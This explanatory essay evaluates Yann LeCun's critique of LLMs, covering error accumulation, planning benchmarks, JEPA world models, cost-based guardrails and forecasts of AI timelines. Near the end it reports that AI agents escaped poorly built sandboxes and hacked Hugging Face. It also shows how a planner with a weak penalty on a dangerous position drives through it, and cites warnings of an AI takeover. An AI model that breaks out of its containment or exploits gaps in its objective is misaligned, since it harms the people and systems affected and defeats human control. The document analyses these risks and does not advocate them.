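LeCun has another argument against long answers, which is that mistakes accumulate. Let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer off course for good. The first token is safe with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, the chance that all n tokens are safe is

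(1 − e) × (1 − e) × … = (1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Now suppose that the system catches and repairs 99 percent of its errors. The rate of fatal errors drops from e to e/100.

| Tokens | No repair, e = 0.001 | 99 percent of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 37% |

Repairing errors allows an answer to be a hundred times longer at the same reliability, but reliability still falls exponentially with length. For very long work, the repair rate has to keep improving.

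LeCun told Fridman that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption", and it does not hold. A model can write a wrong step and correct it a few lines later, so most errors do not ruin the answer. An error can also make later errors more likely. In September 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of simple steps and found that they made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context window. Models that wrote a chain of thought did not have this problem, and the best of them carried out more than 1,000 steps in a row.

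Measurements on realistic tasks resemble LeCun's curve. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. The best model succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about an hour, and did much worse on longer ones. The philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fits the results fairly well. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. But the length of task at which models succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so e, here the chance of failure per minute, kept falling.

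An outside checker can reduce e much further. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof had carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error, the chance of a valid proof would have been less than 1 in 10^7,000. Lean rejects faulty steps, so Claude could retry each one until it was right. Nothing like Lean exists for business strategy or medical advice, so LeCun's worry carries more weight there.

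### From New York to Paris

In LeCun's example of the trip from New York to Paris, each level of the plan has its own quantity to reduce. At the top level it is his distance to Paris, and one level down, his distance to the airport. He starts acting before he has worked out the lower levels, and replans on the way.

Fridman asked whether an LLM could plan a trip by listing ten steps, then ten smaller steps for each, and so on. LeCun agreed that it could for plans like those in its training, but said that in an unfamiliar situation it would have to "regurgitate the template". He added that a person who had never heard of aeroplanes probably couldn't plan the trip either, which makes the failing less specific to LLMs than it sounds.

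Disguised puzzles can test whether an LLM relies on templates. In Blocksworld, a planning problem, a robot arm must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words, so that "pick up" might become "attack". The logic is unchanged, and a conventional planning program does equally well on both. Their 2024 results strongly support LeCun's claim, with the best ordinary LLM solving 62.6 percent of the plain problems and 0.8 percent of the disguised ones.

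That result did not hold for later models. In September 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write long chains of thought. It solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on a harder collection of planning tasks. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. When the researchers disguised the tasks, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer. Familiar wording still helped it, but a system that only repeated templates would have solved almost none of the disguised tasks.

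LeCun also told Fridman that an LLM will "just spit out one token after the other without planning the answer". In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal state of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. One couplet began with a line that ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its internal state already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Choosing an ending and writing towards it is planning, though only over a single line of verse, and the model did this while producing one token at a time, without a written chain of thought.

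Long software tasks are closer to LeCun's example of planning a trip to Paris. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. To add a feature, an agent divides the work into parts, divides those into changes to particular files, runs the tests and revises its plan when they fail. This is hierarchical planning in the ordinary sense. LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels of detail. An LLM learns many of these levels from language, because people already have words for large steps, such as "go to the airport", and small ones, such as "press the button".

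Planning mistakes are often easy to fix in programming, though. In April 2026, LeCun complained that almost no agents can predict the results of their own actions. A coding agent often doesn't need to, because it can run the program, see what happens and undo the change. Someone carrying a full tray downstairs has to predict the results correctly beforehand, and so does an agent that is about to delete a company's only copy of its records.

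## LeCun's alternative and his timeline

LeCun's design for a machine that can predict the results of its own actions has two main parts. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to make the predictions, and a planner uses them to choose actions.

### How a JEPA learns

Take a robot that pushes a block across a table. At time t its camera records an image oₜ, and the robot makes a movement aₜ. A neural network called the encoder, E, turns the image into a representation, which is a much shorter list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, takes this representation and the movement and predicts the representation of the next image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

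‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. Nothing here requires the system to predict pixels, so the encoder can drop the grain of the table, which is no use to the robot.

However, the encoder produces the targets as well as the inputs, which allows a useless solution. If E outputs the same list c for every image and P always outputs c, the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0, the lowest possible value, even though a block and an empty table get the same representation. Researchers call this collapse. A network that predicts pixels can't reach zero loss this way, because training doesn't change the pixels.

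The usual remedy is to add a second term to the loss, a regulariser, which is large when the representations are too alike. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a simple version that LeCun helped to develop. Their encoder turns each image into 192 numbers. The regulariser projects the representations of many images onto 1,024 random directions and measures how closely the values along each direction follow a standard bell curve. Collapsed representations would all have the same value along any given direction, so the penalty would be high. To keep both terms low, the encoder has to give different images different representations that the predictor can still predict.

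In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) removed the regulariser and found that, on a block-pushing task, simple probes could recover none of the tested quantities from the representations. They also warn that a JEPA may keep the wrong details. An unchanging pattern on a wall is very easy to predict, so an encoder can satisfy both terms partly by encoding that pattern.

### Planning by minimising a cost

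LeCun calls his planning method objective-driven AI. The designer chooses an objective, a number that the system should make as small as possible. The planner generates many sequences of actions, uses the predictor to estimate the result of each, and picks the sequence with the lowest number. The system carries out the first action, observes the new situation and plans again. Engineers have controlled industrial plants this way since the 1970s with models they wrote by hand, whereas LeCun's version learns the model.

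For example, a cart on a rail starts at position 0 and has three moves, each −1, 0 or +1, to reach position 3. The cost is the squared distance between its final position and 3. Of the 27 possible sequences, only +1, +1, +1 reaches the goal, at a cost of 0, so the cart makes those moves.

Now suppose that position 2 is dangerous, and the designer adds a penalty to any plan that touches it.

| Plan | No penalty | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 3 |
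|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through 2 to 3 | 0 | 10 | **3** |
| Stop at 2 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Stop at 1 | 4 | **4** | 4 |
| Stay at 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With a penalty of 10, the cart stops at 1, at a cost of 4. With a penalty of 3, it drives through the danger, because 3 is less than 4.

At Davos in January 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, LeCun called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" because developers can only train them to behave well, and an unusual prompt can undo the training. He said the guardrails in an objective-driven system would be hardwired, so no prompt could get round them, and he is right that this is an advantage.

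But the guardrail works only if the penalty is larger than the cost the cart avoids by driving through 2. If the designer triples the weight on distance, stopping at 1 costs 12, and the cart drives through 2 even with the penalty of 10. A stricter rule could reject every plan that touches 2, regardless of the weights, but the planner would still check only *predicted* positions. If the rail is wet and a single move carries the cart from 0 to 2, the rule won't have blocked that move if the model predicted a stop at 1. And if the encoder has dropped a detail, such as a hand on the rail, no cost computed from its representations can account for the hand.

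Most rules are also hard to turn into a cost function. A formula can easily express "do not touch position 2" but not "do not hurt anyone", and a system that learned the cost of hurting people from examples could get it wrong in unfamiliar situations, as an LLM can. Digital Watch reports that in July 2025 LeCun accepted that designing such guardrails was not a solved problem. He still expected AI to become as safe as jetliners. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, pointed out that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all.

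So far, researchers have mostly tested these planners without guardrails. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, applied one to recorded drives. The planner minimized only the distance to a goal image. It scored 84.1 on driving quality alone, but 67.3 with the benchmark's safety terms included. The gap shows why a driving system needs guardrails, but the study didn't test whether the kind LeCun proposes would close it.

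### What the systems can do

The largest demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta presented in June 2025. They trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The model could then control arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

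| | V-JEPA 2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Over 1 million hours of video, under 62 hours of robot recordings | 20,000 recorded episodes of the task |
| Task | Pick up an object and place it elsewhere, with a real arm | Push a T-shaped block to a target, in a 2D simulation |
| Success | 80% with a cup, 65% with a box | 96% |
| Planning time | 16 seconds per action | Under 1 second per plan |

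V-JEPA 2's result is impressive for so little robot data, but people did part of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the model pictures of intermediate goals, such as the object in the gripper, as well as the final goal. The model only had to plan the arm's movements from each picture to the next.

LeWorldModel's planner starts with 300 random action sequences, keeps the best 30, tries new ones similar to those, and repeats this up to 30 times. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a system built on a large ready-made vision encoder. DINO-WM succeeded 92 percent of the time on the same block task, but did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube in 3D. LeWorldModel also fell behind on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms.

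An experiment by Maes and colleagues supports LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. When they also trained the model to reconstruct the image, its success at pushing the block fell from 96 to 86 percent. In another test, the model's prediction error rose sharply when objects suddenly jumped to a random place. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So the model had learned something about how objects move. But it had learned this separately for each small simulated world, from thousands of recordings. Probes could also barely recover the cube's orientation.

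Maes and colleagues also found that prediction errors build up as plans get longer, because each predicted representation is the input for the next prediction. LeCun sees the same problem in LLMs. The planner corrects for these errors by planning again from a new image, much as a coding agent runs its tests and fixes what failed.

### Longer plans

Each LeWorldModel plan covers only 25 time steps of the simulation. Planning further ahead is difficult partly because distance from the goal can be misleading. To reach a spot on the other side of a wall, a robot may first have to move away from it, towards a door. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues (2026) trained representations so that the distance between two of them roughly reflects how many steps separate the situations they represent. In one version of the wall task, success rose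 from 55 percent with a standard JEPA to 71 percent. In mazes with new layouts, it rose from 54 to 63 percent.

Another obstacle is the number of possible action sequences. LeWAM, from October 2026, learns from recordings which actions are plausible, so its planner starts with sensible suggestions instead of random ones. When Fu and colleagues set goals 100 steps away on four tasks, LeWAM succeeded 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for LeWorldModel, and planned about 32 times faster. This is a large improvement, but LeWAM still failed more than half the time, and few people would call planning 100 steps ahead long-term.

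Neither method plans at several levels of detail. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its system, the world model predicts the result of a whole skill, such as stacking one block on another, in a single step. A separate network turns the skill into 256 small motor commands. With skill names and rules written by hand, the system solved more than 90 percent of simulated block puzzles that needed up to six skills, but did worse on longer ones. A version that learned its own codes for the skills succeeded as often on single skills, but only half to three quarters as often on puzzles of two to five skills.

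Even that version learned from demonstrations that people had already divided into skills, and LeCun said nobody knew how to find the right divisions. The names and rules also gave the system the kind of help an LLM gets from language. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues describe another design, HWM, which learns models at several timescales and uses the goals predicted at one level to guide the level below. Of these systems, HWM is the closest to LeCun's example of planning a trip to Paris.

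### Reasoning and memory

By LeCun's definition, a planner that searches for an answer is reasoning, and it can search longer when a problem is harder. LeWorldModel's planner doesn't extend its search this way because its designers set the maximum number of rounds in advance, but they could easily change that. These systems handle a narrow range of problems. They have found ways to move blocks, dots and cars, but nothing in these experiments resembles the mathematical work that LLMs can now do.

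Persistent memory is missing too. LeWorldModel uses at most three past images in its block tasks and keeps no record of earlier ones. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (November 2026) described a world model, developed with LeCun, that adjusts while it plans if an object turns out to be lighter than expected or the lighting changes. It therefore keeps learning after training, while the weights of most LLM products stay fixed. But such adjustment is different from long-term memory, and an LLM agent with stored notes is better at remembering, months later, where the neighbours keep their key.

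Some of this may be because so little work has gone into the approach. Of the 163 systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues, only 5 were JEPA models, while 63 used diffusion. But the survey focused on models that generate images or scenes, so it probably undercounts JEPAs.

### AMI Labs

LeCun founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs) in Paris in December 2025 and is its executive chairman. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment company, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' consultations.

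The company plans to develop world models for industry, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, but it does not expect a product for about five years. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). It has so far released only research, including the driving system and its code. Investors have put in a billion dollars, which shows that they take the idea seriously but is not evidence that it works.

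### LeCun's forecasts

In March 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that human-level AI would take at least ten years and probably much longer. His reason was that researchers still had to invent each part, including memory, hierarchical planning and learning from video, and then get the parts to work together.

His forecasts became somewhat shorter after that. At Davos in January 2025 he hoped for systems of a completely different kind within three to five years, and predicted that by then "nobody in their right mind" would use LLMs as the central part of an AI system. He also said that human-level AI would not arrive within two years. In July 2025 he said that machines might match people in nearly all fields within a decade. He could not imagine being "on a good path" to that in less than five years, and thought it would probably take longer.

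LeCun's two-year forecast ends in January 2027 and looks likely to prove correct, since no machine can yet do everything a person can. His forecast about LLMs ends between January 2028 and January 2030. Almost two years in, LLMs are still at the centre of the most capable systems, so a great deal would have to change quickly for it to come true.

Many people who expect scaling to work have much shorter timelines. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI", better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could arrive as early as 2026. A year later Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

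These forecasts are about different kinds of AI. Amodei's powerful AI needs no body, and Altman's researcher can work entirely on a computer. Either could exist before the robot LeCun is waiting for, one that can clear the table.

### If AI does the research

This difference leads to the main reply to LeCun's timeline. AI research happens mostly on computers. Someone reads papers, has an idea, writes code, trains a model and checks the score. If LLMs become good enough at this, they could invent the missing parts, including a better world model. An LLM that can't load a dishwasher might then help design a system that can, and we could no longer reliably predict when each part will arrive from how long people would need to invent it.

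LeCun's own research is a good candidate for automation by AI agents. LeWorldModel trains in a few hours, and a simulator scores it automatically. In one experiment, randomly switching off 10 percent of the predictor's units during training raised the success rate from 78 to 96 percent. An AI agent could try hundreds of changes like this without any experience of handling physical objects.

This would speed up research only so much. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, doing all the thinking and coding instantly would only double the pace. Real robots also have to collect data in real time. And inventing a new design is harder than adjusting a known one, especially when there is no automatic test for whether a system understands the world as well as a cat does. So the reply doesn't establish that timelines are short, but it does show that LeCun can't infer a long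 timeline from LLMs' lack of physical skill alone. He would also have to argue that LLMs can't do the research.

That is hard to reconcile with what he said in Seoul in October 2026, when he exempted mathematics and software development from his claim that AI only reproduces what people already know. AI research is mostly those two things. The closest he came to addressing this in Seoul, according to iNews24, was to say that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear and rule over people. This is an argument against a sudden jump, but gradual progress can still be fast, and automated research could make it faster.

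### Extinction

LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. As Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he also had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue AI agents. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

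He may be right about the sandboxes. But an objective-driven system also does exactly what someone asked in a way nobody wanted when its cost function leaves something out, as with the cart that has no penalty on position 2.

LeCun's lack of concern about LLMs also depends on their staying limited. At Davos he said that they were "intrinsically unsafe" but not particularly dangerous, because they were "not particularly smart either". If he is wrong about how far LLMs can go, the world will have very capable systems that, by his own account, nobody can reliably control.
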